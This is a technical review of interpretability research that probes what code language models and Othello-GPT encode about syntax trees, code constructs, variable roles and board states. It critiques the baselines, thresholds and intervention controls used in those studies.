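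A rule that looks up only one symbol at a time can group some arithmetic correctly. Suppose it always predicts a height of 4 just before a `+`, 3 just after it, 2 just before a `*` and 1 just after it. It then groups both `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` correctly, but fails on `(a + b) * c`, where the brackets override the usual order. Rules like this are roughly what the word-vector baseline can learn, and it scored only 0.36, so the simplest form of the objection fails. Rules that use a few more tokens might still explain much of the rest. Scoring the probe separately on code where brackets or distant tokens decide the structure would help settle this.

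In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found a simple pattern behind some earlier results. Other researchers had studied attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, and found that strong weights mostly connect syntactically related tokens. But in code, a token is always syntactically related to the next one unless a line break separates them, so a part of the network that always gives the most weight to the next token will look as if it follows the grammar. When Anand and colleagues included weaker weights, attention covered only 30–40% of syntactic relations.

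They also tested activations without training a classifier. Their method groups pairs of tokens into clusters and labels each new pair by the nearest cluster. The task was to predict how many links in the syntax tree, from two to six, separate a keyword from another token. In `if var1:`, the distance from `if` to `var1` is 2, but in `if var1 == var2:` it is 3. At GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy fell from 84% for pairs two links apart to 57% for pairs six links apart. Guessing at random among the five distances would give 20%.

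Anand and colleagues conclude that the activations don't contain enough information for this task, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The figures are well above chance, and they come from the last layer, while *AST-Probe* found the most syntax in the middle ones. Clustering also uses every direction in the activation equally, so a large difference in, say, the tokens' meaning can hide a small difference in syntax. *AST-Probe* got worse trees for the same reason when it kept too many directions. But the decline with distance fits the suspicion that local patterns account for much of what probes find.

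### Fifteen separate properties

Recovering a whole tree yields one score for many different abilities. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, tested 15 properties of Java code separately, with eight code models and the English model BERT. For most tests, a linear probe received a single summary activation for an entire method (a named block of code that performs a task). Some of the results, in percent correct:

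| Test | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 |
| Is a data type misspelled? | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| Are two neighbouring tokens swapped? | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| Has a random keyword replaced another? | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Deepest level of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 |
| Number of loops, "if" blocks and similar structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
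| Number of independent routes through the code | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 |

The keyword test guards against memorising by testing the probe on keywords it has never seen. For example, the probe might learn the category of data types from `int` and `double` and then have to classify `float` and `short`. An accuracy of 79.2% on ten categories therefore shows that the activations group keywords in a way that extends to new ones. BERT reaches 54.0%, which shows that part of this grouping can be learned from English.

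The code models did less well on the structural tests, where BERT beat six of the eight on both indentation and the number of routes. Karmakar and Robbes attribute this to the weakness of the code models rather than the strength of BERT. Their probes were much better at recognising that a method had no loops or other structures than at counting them.

*AST-Probe* recovers three quarters of a tree from GraphCodeBERT's activations, while *INSPECT* recovers the number of loops and similar structures only 39.5% of the time. The tests used different languages, but the more important difference is probably that *AST-Probe* reads the activations of every token, while *INSPECT* uses a single activation for a whole method. The network may encode each loop at its own tokens without computing the total. A low score on *INSPECT*'s test is therefore not evidence that syntax is missing from the other activations.

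The swapped-token test may be the best evidence that some models learned syntax from code. It changes `int foo = 4;` into `int = foo 4;`, which keeps the same tokens but breaks the grammar. BERT scores barely above chance. CodeBERT reaches 71.2% and GraphCodeBERT 69.4%, but none of the other six exceeds 55%. CodeBERT may have benefited from training that included spotting tokens replaced with plausible alternatives. CodeT5 scores 54.8%, although the tree probe reached 0.70 on its Python activations. Apparently, a probe can recover fairly good trees from a network's activations even when a basic syntax error is not easy to detect in its summary.

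### Node types and renamed variables in larger models

The networks in *AST-Probe* and *INSPECT* are all small by current standards, and those in the latter have at most 223 million parameters. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) studied two much larger text generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the type of syntax-tree node that each token belongs to, such as a function definition or a "for" statement. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose.

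This result is nearly the opposite of *AST-Probe*'s, where the middle layers did best, but the tasks differ. The token `for` usually belongs to a "for" statement, so a probe can often predict the node type by recognising the token, which should be easiest in the early layers. *INSPECT*'s keyword test also peaked at the first layer. Rebuilding a tree, as in *AST-Probe*, requires information about how tokens combine, which has to come from context. A table of the most common node type for each token would make a good baseline. If it matched the probe's high accuracy in the early layers, that accuracy would reflect vocabulary more than syntax.

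Yin and colleagues also tested whether activations depend on the names programmers choose. They took functions from a coding benchmark, replaced every user-defined variable name with a random string, and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. They averaged each version's activations over all tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. The similarity was highest at layers 8–15 in Llama and stayed high across layers 31–43 in Qwen. Versions of the same function in different programming languages were also most similar in or near these layers. Yin and colleagues call them "concept layers", where the network represents what code does independently of how it looks.

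A high similarity score should be compared with a baseline from unrelated functions. Suppose all activations at a layer share a component of length 10, and each function adds its own component of length 3, perpendicular to all the others. Any two functions then have a cosine similarity of 100/109, or about 0.92. Yin and colleagues partly address this by using the same layers to find pairs of programs that do the same thing, which would not work if all functions had equally similar activations. But renaming variables also leaves every keyword, operator and bracket in place, so similar activations may just reflect similar text. Changing a single `<` to `>` would be a better test. If a layer represents what the code does, that edit should change its activations more than renaming all the variables.

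Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, but they studied a variable's role in the program rather than its place in the syntax tree. In `if x < min: min = x`, for example, the role of `min` is to hold the best value so far. They trained probes for 11 such roles on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a variable with the role scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

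Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 0.88. A baseline given only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49. So the probes rely little on the variable's own name. They may still rely on the other names and the comments, which were left unchanged.

When an edit removed the role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a baseline that used only the text of the code. But the score usually didn't fall enough to change the answer, and at the cut-off chosen beforehand, the probes still assigned the role to about 70% of the edited variables. Using such a probe to check code would produce many false alarms.

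Vasson and colleagues also intervened on features linked to the roles. In the largest Gemma model, removing a feature made the role disappear from the generated code in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across the three models tested, role changes in working programs were not clearly more common with these features than with random ones. The interventions therefore provide little evidence that the models use these features to choose a variable's role.

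An even stricter renaming test would use misleading names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) gives a program the names from an unrelated one and checks whether a model's answers shift towards the unrelated program's meaning. The same test would work for activations. Suppose a sorting function is given names from a banking program. If its activations at some layer are closer to the banking program's than to the original sorting function's, that layer depends more on names than on what the code does.

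### Whole trees in large models

Nobody seems to have repeated whole-tree recovery on a large generative code model. In their October 2026 survey of related work, Vasson and colleagues cite only *AST-Probe* for complete trees. Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, reused the method to find faulty lines in AI-written code, but they applied it to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5. They fine-tuned each model to detect faulty code, recovered a tree from its activations, and compared it with the code's actual syntax tree to identify which lines had influenced the classification. The top-ranked line was faulty in 43% of cases, and at least one of the top ten lines was faulty in 83%.

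That is a practical success, but it doesn't establish that the recovered tree shows what the model relied on. The probe makes many mistakes even on ordinary code, and fine-tuning can itself remove syntactic information. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that training a small code model to infer data types made short distances in the syntax tree harder to read from its activations, while the same training made them easier to read in a second model with a different architecture. Comparing the trees recovered before and after fine-tuning would show which differences are related to faulty code.

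The results for small models may not carry over to large ones. In Anand and colleagues' tests, models with billions of parameters did worse than most of the smaller ones. The larger models may encode less syntax, or syntax may make up a smaller share of their larger activations, which would make it harder for a clustering method to detect. A trained projection could help distinguish these explanations. Diego-Simón and colleagues have already used one successfully on English in models with 7 billion parameters.

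The method would need one change for most text generators, because a node's height depends on the nodes beneath it, including later code that the model hasn't processed when it computes a token's activation. In `selected = element`, the assignment has a height of 2, but in `selected = a + b * c` it has a height of 6, and the two lines are identical up to the `=`. Counting levels down from the top of the tree avoids most of this problem, because the preceding code usually determines how deeply a token is nested. For the two-line example, the list would be (1, 2, 0) instead of (2, 1, 3), and splitting at the smallest number first would give the same tree.

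If a probe recovers syntax trees more accurately from one code model than from another, the first model is not necessarily better at programming. Hernández López and colleagues note that GraphCodeBERT beats CodeBERT in tree recovery and on several practical tasks, but its lead in recovering Python trees is only 0.003. For English, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that syntax probes' scores did not explain how well models did on tests of grammar. Researchers could test whether a code model uses the tree by shifting its activations so that the probe places the next line outside a loop instead of inside it, then checking whether the model indents that line differently.

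## Function definitions, loops and the keywords that mark them

A Python programmer defines a function with the keyword `def`, as in `def area(r):`. The word rarely appears in code otherwise, so a probe for "function definition" could do very well by detecting only `def`. A line such as `note = "def"` can distinguish a probe that detects function definitions from one that detects only the word, because it contains `def` but defines no function. AST-Probe may likewise recover some node labels by detecting keywords.

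*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) bases an experiment on this contrast. The experiment uses 58 items in Python and 57 in Rust, and two code models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Only 24 of the Python items are constructs with a keyword, such as `for` loops, and the other 34 are built-in names, such as `print`.

The activations clearly differ between a word used as a keyword and the same word in a string or comment. The evidence that particular neurons are dedicated to particular constructs is much weaker, especially for function definitions.

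### From prompts to a set of neurons

Wilam wrote two groups of prompts for each item. The first group contains the construct in varied surroundings, with different variable names, inside or outside a function, and with or without unrelated code nearby. The second contains the keyword without the construct. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* (2026), which introduced the method two months earlier on a small Python model, gives these examples for `break`, among others:

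- `msg = "for break results"`
- `x = 42 # break`
- `breakdown_count = 5`

Each layer of these models has a block that processes one token at a time and adds a list of numbers to that token's activation. A "neuron" here is one entry in that list. The method then has five steps:

1. Run each prompt through the model and record the neurons at the prompt's last token.
2. Count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.
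3. Keep the neurons that are active across all the construct prompts. Call this set A.
4. Do the same for the keyword-only prompts to get set B.
5. Remove from A every neuron that is also in B. The rest are the "concept-only" neurons.

The concept fraction is the number of concept-only neurons divided by the size of A. Here is an invented layer with ten neurons:

| Prompt | Active neurons |
|---|---|
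| `for` loop over a list | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| `for` loop over a range | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| "for" in a string | 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 |
| "for" in a comment | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 |

Set A is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and set B is {3, 4, 5, 6}. Neurons 1 and 2 are concept-only, so the concept fraction is 2/5, or 0.4. Neurons 3 to 5 may respond to the word "for" or be active on any Python code, and the method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

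### Do the two models agree?

Wilam ranked the items by concept fraction in each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task of predicting code determines which constructs get dedicated neurons, whatever the model.

The average concept fractions suggest a simpler explanation for the Python result:

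| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained statements, such as `import` | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other keyword constructs, such as `for` and `def` | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-in names ("objects" in Rust) | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| All items | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.215 | 0.201 |

In both models, Python's built-in names score well below its constructs. If each model ranked all 24 constructs above all 34 built-in names but ordered each group at random, the rank correlation between the models would still average 0.73. A correlation of 0.64 therefore doesn't show that the models put the constructs in a similar order. Calculating the correlation for the 24 constructs alone would test this.

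The Rust groups are much closer together, so the correlation of 0.67 is better evidence of agreement. But both models were given the same kinds of prompt. If one item's construct prompts happen to differ more from its keyword-only prompts than another item's do, for example in length, the first item may get a higher fraction in both models. Running the prompts through an untrained network would show how much of the ranking comes from the prompts.

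Rust's average score is 2.9 times Python's in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes a word's role clearer. The increase was largest for constructs with weak scores in Python, at 7.2 times for `return`, 5.1 for `for` and 4.4 for `if`. But much of the gap in the averages comes from the last group, where Python has functions like `print` and Rust has types like `Option`. If Rust's group had scored 0.024 in Qwen, as Python's did, Rust's average would have been only 1.4 times Python's.

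Code length could also matter. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) collected solutions to the same programming problems in 11 languages. The Rust solutions averaged about 1,700 characters and the Python ones about 280. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a language's activations and those for English descriptions depended heavily on the length of its code, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value. Wilam's prompts are short snippets, so the effect may be smaller for them, but a comparison between Python and Rust should use prompts of similar length.

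### Different layers, or a different cut-off?

In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the concept fraction peaked around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it peaked at layers 6–7 for both. Wilam concludes that where constructs are processed depends on the model, and warns that a probe placed at a fixed layer may not transfer from one model to another. The warning is sensible, but the peaks may reflect the threshold more than the models.

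Wilam reports that DeepSeek's sets are nearly empty before layers 10–12 for six of the Python statements, including `import` and `break`. The fraction peaks before those layers, so for these statements it may depend on only a few neurons. If A contains only four neurons, one more concept-only neuron raises the fraction by 25 percentage points. Qwen's late layers have the opposite problem, because nearly every neuron in them is active.

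A threshold suited the sparse model in *CSP-Atlas* because most of its neurons are, by design, exactly zero on any given input. Wilam warned there that in an ordinary, dense model a threshold would be "an arbitrary cut through a dense distribution", and both models in the July study are dense. A neuron that averages 0.45 on keyword-only prompts and 0.55 on loops counts as concept-only, while one that averages 0.6 on keyword-only prompts and 6 on loops counts as shared, although it responds far more strongly to loops.

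The threshold also matters more in the dense models. In the sparse model, constructs had higher concept fractions than built-in names at all nine combinations of settings. In the dense models, nearly all neurons were active at a threshold of 0.001, the fractions were close to zero at 0.1, and a pattern appeared only at 0.5.

### What the intersection adds

The method varies each prompt to discard neurons that respond to incidental details, such as a variable's name. It keeps only neurons that are active on at least 80% of a prompt's 50 variations. In the dense models this filter removed nothing, because every neuron above the threshold was active on all 50. Wilam takes this as a sign that the neurons are stable detectors of the construct.

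If the same neurons are active on all 50 variations, this can equally mean that the variations filtered nothing out, since any one of them would have produced the same set. A neuron that is above 0.5 on every input, with or without a loop, would also pass. Only the comparison between different settings, such as a loop over a list and a loop over a dictionary, could still remove neurons, and the study doesn't report how many it removed.

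Such perfect consistency is also surprising. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and some should fall just above 0.5 on one prompt and just below it on another. Wilam (2026) later pointed out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a neuron's value changes with the names, nesting and length of the code. There may be a simple explanation. If the software averaged the 50 values before applying the threshold, each neuron would pass or fail for all of them at once. The July paper doesn't describe such a step, but it would be worth checking.

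### Accurate probes and small effects

For the 24 Python constructs, Wilam also trained linear probes on Qwen to distinguish construct prompts from keyword-only prompts. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt is decodable. This result doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

Wilam tested whether Qwen uses the concept-only neurons by setting them to zero, one layer at a time, and measuring the change in the log-probability of an expected token. The effect in the table is the change on construct prompts compared with the change on matching keyword-only prompts, at the layer where the effect was largest. A negative number means that zeroing the neurons lowered the token's log-probability more when the construct was present.

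| Construct | Neurons removed | Effect | Effect of a random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` loop | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear passes, function definitions and `for` loops as marginal, and `break` as a failure. Even the clear passes show small effects. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an effect of −0.054 would reduce a probability of 50% to 47.4%. For function definitions, the effect for concept-only neurons would reduce it to 49.1%, and the effect for random neurons would reduce it to 49.6%.

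These numbers are noisy: the random sets' effects range from −0.066 to +0.066, which is wider than the range for the concept-only sets. Picking the layer with the largest effect also favours the concept-only neurons, unless the layer is picked the same way for the random sets. The four passes would be more convincing with a few hundred random sets for each construct and a layer chosen in advance.

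Removal had no measurable effect for constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons, although the probes for them were still over 97% accurate. Wilam suggests that this is because much of the information sits in neurons below the threshold. That may be right, but the probes could also be accurate because the two kinds of prompt differ in ways unrelated to the construct.

### What else changes in a string or comment

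The July study probes every prompt at its last token. The three keyword-only examples for `break` end in a quotation mark, a comment and a number, while a prompt with a loop often ends inside an indented block. A neuron that responds to indented blocks would therefore look like a loop neuron. A probe could also rely on the identity of the last token, which would explain why accuracy is already so high in the first layer. The Java comment study had a similar problem, since its probes could rely on prose or comment marks.

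Neurons that are active in ordinary code of any kind but inactive inside strings and comments are in A but not in B, so they are wrongly counted as specific to whichever construct the researcher is testing. Neurons that respond only to strings and comments don't cause this error, because they are never in A.

A simple control would replace the keyword with an ordinary word, so that `msg = "for break results"` becomes `msg = "for green results"`. If set B hardly changes, the subtraction is removing the effects of strings and ordinary code, not of the keyword. Another control would compare loops with other indented blocks, such as `if` statements. Neurons active on both aren't specific to loops.

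Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles*, from November 2026, fixes several of these problems in a different model, OpenCoder-1.5B. It reads the neurons at the keyword itself, so the token is nearly always the same in both kinds of prompt. It also replaces the threshold with a graded measure. For each neuron, it converts a value x into

z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₀ is the neuron's average on ordinary code at a similar kind of position and σ₀ is how much it usually varies there. A neuron's score for a construct is its average z on construct prompts minus its average z on keyword-only prompts. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's "carriers".

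These scores suggest that the model responds to more than the word. Python uses `for` in loops and in comprehensions, such as `[x * 2 for x in items]`, which build a list in a single expression. The carriers for the two uses overlap by only 25–27%. Two random sets would overlap by 5%, and two separately generated batches of loop prompts overlap by 87%. But when the model processes `for`, only the text before it can distinguish a loop from a comprehension, so some of these neurons may just respond to the start of a statement.

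The generator was designed to match the keyword-only prompts to the construct prompts, but the two sets still differ in other ways. For function definitions, the share of prompts containing one accompanying construct differed by 53 percentage points between the sets, although the design allowed a difference of at most 15. Almost all the keyword-only prompts also put the word in a string, comment or name, so the contrast between code and text remains.

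The November study includes the untrained baseline that the July one lacks. When the network had random weights, probes separated the two kinds of prompt with a median accuracy of 65% using one set of activations and 80% using another. Some of the probes' success therefore comes from the prompts and the network's architecture. After 4 billion tokens of training, the median was already 99.8%, and it stayed near that level, so accuracy can't show which constructs the model represents better.

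### Stronger removals, but not for `def`

Removing the carriers from OpenCoder did much more damage than the removals in Qwen. The test covered 16 constructs whose grammar determines what comes next, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. At the end of training, removing the carriers raised the model's loss at those positions by a median of 0.40 more than removing random neurons, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by about 0.67. For 8 of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. The largest effect was 5.95, for `try`.

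This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons, but not that they are specific to one construct. The carriers for `for` are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs, and the test measured damage only at the construct's own positions, so neurons that matter for all code would also pass it. Removing the carriers for `while` and measuring the damage to `for` loops would help distinguish construct-specific neurons from general ones.

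Wilam's results don't include function definitions. Wilam kept a construct only if the most common token at the keyword's position appeared in at least 80% of its prompts. For function definitions, that token appeared in about half, because the model's tokenizer splits text around `def` in different ways. The marginal result from Qwen is therefore still the main evidence on whether a model uses neurons that respond to a function definition and not just to its keyword.

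Even when a construct has carriers, they can change during training. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder through 2 trillion tokens of training. Only 14% of the carriers measured at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Removing the old carriers at that point did not do clearly more damage than removing random neurons, although the model's loss at the tested positions had mostly stayed flat. A neuron identified as a carrier for loops at one point in training may therefore have little to do with them later.

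### Python loops and Rust loops

If a neuron responds to loops and not to the word `for`, it should also respond to loops in another language. Wilam compared concept-only neurons for seven pairs of Python and Rust constructs. The sharing figure is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. Here are the results, with the languages' main keywords added:

| Role | Python and Rust keywords | DeepSeek | Qwen |
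|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | `for` in both | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | `if` in both | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | `return` in both | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Loop control | `break` in both | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Type definition | `class`, `struct` | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Module import | `import`, `use` | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | `def`, `fn` | 0.149 | 0.038 |

Wilam counts a pair as shared if its figure is at least 0.10, so only function definitions in Qwen fall short. The suggested reason is that `def` and `fn` look too different, and that Python marks a function's body by indentation and Rust by braces. But the bodies of loops and branches also differ in this way, and these pairs share more neurons than almost any others.

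The keywords fit the results better. In Qwen, all four pairs with the same keyword share more neurons than any of the three pairs with different keywords, and DeepSeek has only one exception. The subtraction may not have removed all of the response to the keyword. Alternatively, a common keyword may have helped the models learn a common representation during training. Adding JavaScript would help test the role of spelling, because it uses `import` like Python but `function` instead of `def`. If Python and JavaScript imports shared far more neurons than Python and Rust imports, spelling would be a likely reason.

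The 0.10 cut-off should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the larger set covers a fifth of a layer's neurons, about 20% of a random set will fall within it. Average overlap is nearly twice as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen, which could partly be because DeepSeek's sets are larger.

### Keywords from other languages

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) looked for shared keywords inside two Llama-family models. The researchers had the models translate code between seven programming languages and applied the "logit lens", which runs a model's final word-prediction step on an activation from an earlier layer. In one example, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. Intermediate layers instead produced words such as "range" and "until", which are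 not keywords in either language. This suggests that the model had information about the loop's range that wasn't tied to Rust's symbol for it.

Across the translation tasks, the output language's keywords appeared most often, followed by those of C++ and C#. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists, so they would get more matches by chance. Kargaran and colleagues also found that activations for C# were the most similar overall to those for other languages. Diera and colleagues controlled for code length and for a direction common to all activations, and found no single central programming language in the three models they tested.

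Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages and English by selecting neurons that were often active on one or two languages and less often on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons selected for a language mostly harmed performance on that language, but the method worked poorly for Java and C#, which closely resemble other languages. In CodeLlama, English was the only language for which the method clearly worked.

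Yin and colleagues tried the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often the model wrote working programs. Removing the supposed Python neurons lowered its success rate in Python from 46.3% to 42.8%, and lowered its JavaScript rate further, from 40.9% to 26.0%. They then selected neurons by multiplying each one's activity by the gradient of the model's loss. Removing these neurons reduced the Python rate to 7.9%, compared with 37.8% when they removed a random set of the same size. The JavaScript rate also fell, to 9.2%, so these neurons mattered a great deal but were not specific to Python.

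Wilam's July study also selected neurons by their activity alone. Weighting them by the gradient could give a clearer answer for function definitions if the test also measures the damage to other constructs.

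## Black and white squares in Othello

A probe can fail because its labels divide things differently from the network. For example, linear probes did poorly at finding black and white discs in a network that predicts Othello moves. When other researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes found them almost perfectly. Interventions also give good evidence that the network uses these categories to predict moves, though perhaps not all of them.

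### A network trained only on moves

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour, so a disc can change colour many times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token is the name of a square, such as "E3", and the input contains no rules, colours or board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it wasn't just recalling games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter of the possible games. That copy's top prediction was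 illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. These are the error rates across the model's eight layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

The nonlinear probe did best at layer 7, where its error was 1.7%. On the untrained network its error was 26.2%, so the probe can't work out the flips from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

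The linear probes had learned very little about colour. The board starts with 4 discs and each move adds one, so over a full game discs cover about 53% of the squares on average. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares, and the linear probes were only a few percentage points better. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

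### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network with new labels. On Black's turns they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on White's turns they did the reverse. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with the colour labels. A nonlinear probe reached 98.7% with the colour labels.

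Nanda points out in an earlier post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the network plays both black and white moves. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", but a rule stated in terms of colour needs a separate version for each player.

A little algebra shows why linear probes for colour fail. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then m × t:

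| Turn | Disc | m | t | Colour, m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the activation contains only m and t. A linear probe computes the score am + ct + b, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black rows are a + c + b and −a − c + b, which add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores for the two white rows also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. So no linear probe can get all four rows right.

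On Black's turns alone, t is always 1 and the colour equals m, so a linear probe for "mine" is also a perfect probe for "black". On White's turns the same probe gets every colour wrong. If a researcher trains one colour probe on both players' turns, the two halves of the data push its weights in opposite directions.

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to solve the problem. Each unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If one receives m + t and the other −m − t, the sum of their outputs minus 1 equals m × t in all four rows. The accurate nonlinear probes may therefore have read ownership and turn from the network and combined them into colour themselves.

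Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and compared linear probes under both labellings:

| Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 90.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Both teams also found parts of the network's attention that use only the moves of the player about to move, and others that use only the opponent's. This is evidence of how the network itself groups moves, and it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the board.

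Relabelling is a useful test because it keeps the activations and the type of probe the same. If accuracy jumps, the old labels were at least part of the problem. A similar change for code models would be counting the levels of a syntax tree from the top instead of the bottom. The new labels should come from an idea about the task, as they did here, and researchers should confirm them on new data, because trying hundreds of labellings may turn up one that fits by chance.

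### Who placed the disc

A probe could do fairly well on the new labels by detecting which player placed each disc, without detecting any flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well this would work by training ordinary classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who played on each square and how long ago, but leaves out the flips. The best classifier was 80% accurate for colour and 81% for ownership.

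Garg's linear colour probe on Othello-GPT scored 74.5%, below both this baseline and a linear classifier given the same summary, which scored 76%. The linear ownership probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The baseline is a better comparison than Nanda and colleagues' untrained network, where the probe's accuracy was at most 37%, less than always answering "empty" would score.

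Garg used much less training data than the original studies, which limited the nonlinear colour probe to 89.2% accuracy. With the same amount of data, a linear probe learned ownership almost perfectly, so ownership is easier to extract from this network than colour.

### Editing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing one square at a time:

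1. Give the network part of a game and choose a disc to flip.
2. Adjust the activation for the last move until the nonlinear probe reads the flipped colour, and repeat this at each later layer.
3. Work out which moves would be legal on the edited board, and call their number N.
4. Compare them with the network's N most likely moves, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error.

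On 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means at most 6% of the boards had any error.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a probe's "mine" or "yours" vector at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc with the "empty" vector left 0.02. The two methods probably work alike. Colour is ownership times turn (m × t), so raising m makes a disc blacker on Black's turn and whiter on White's. Li and colleagues' method recalculates the best direction for each activation, so it can raise ownership on one player's turns and lower it on the other's, which a fixed "black" vector can't do.

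These results are much more convincing than those for comments in Java. Both Othello studies compare the edits only with no intervention. Random pushes would be a stricter control, but their absence matters less here. A random push might easily make a network write worse code, but it is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board that the researchers chose in advance.

The network may also have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. This was true even when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors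 from 1.99 to 0.11.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time instead. They changed the activation after one possible move so that the probe's output matched the board after a different move. The network's predictions then shifted towards those for the other move, but mainly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had almost no effect, although the probes were 99.5% accurate there. Probes on the object-counting network were also accurate at a layer where the information no longer affected the answer.

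They also trained a one-layer network whose activations contained the board, but the network did not appear to use it. This result may reflect a limit of the test more than a limit of the network. The probe reads the layer's output, and if the board is also edited there, only the final prediction step remains. That step is too simple to work out which discs a move would trap, so the edit could hardly produce the right moves.

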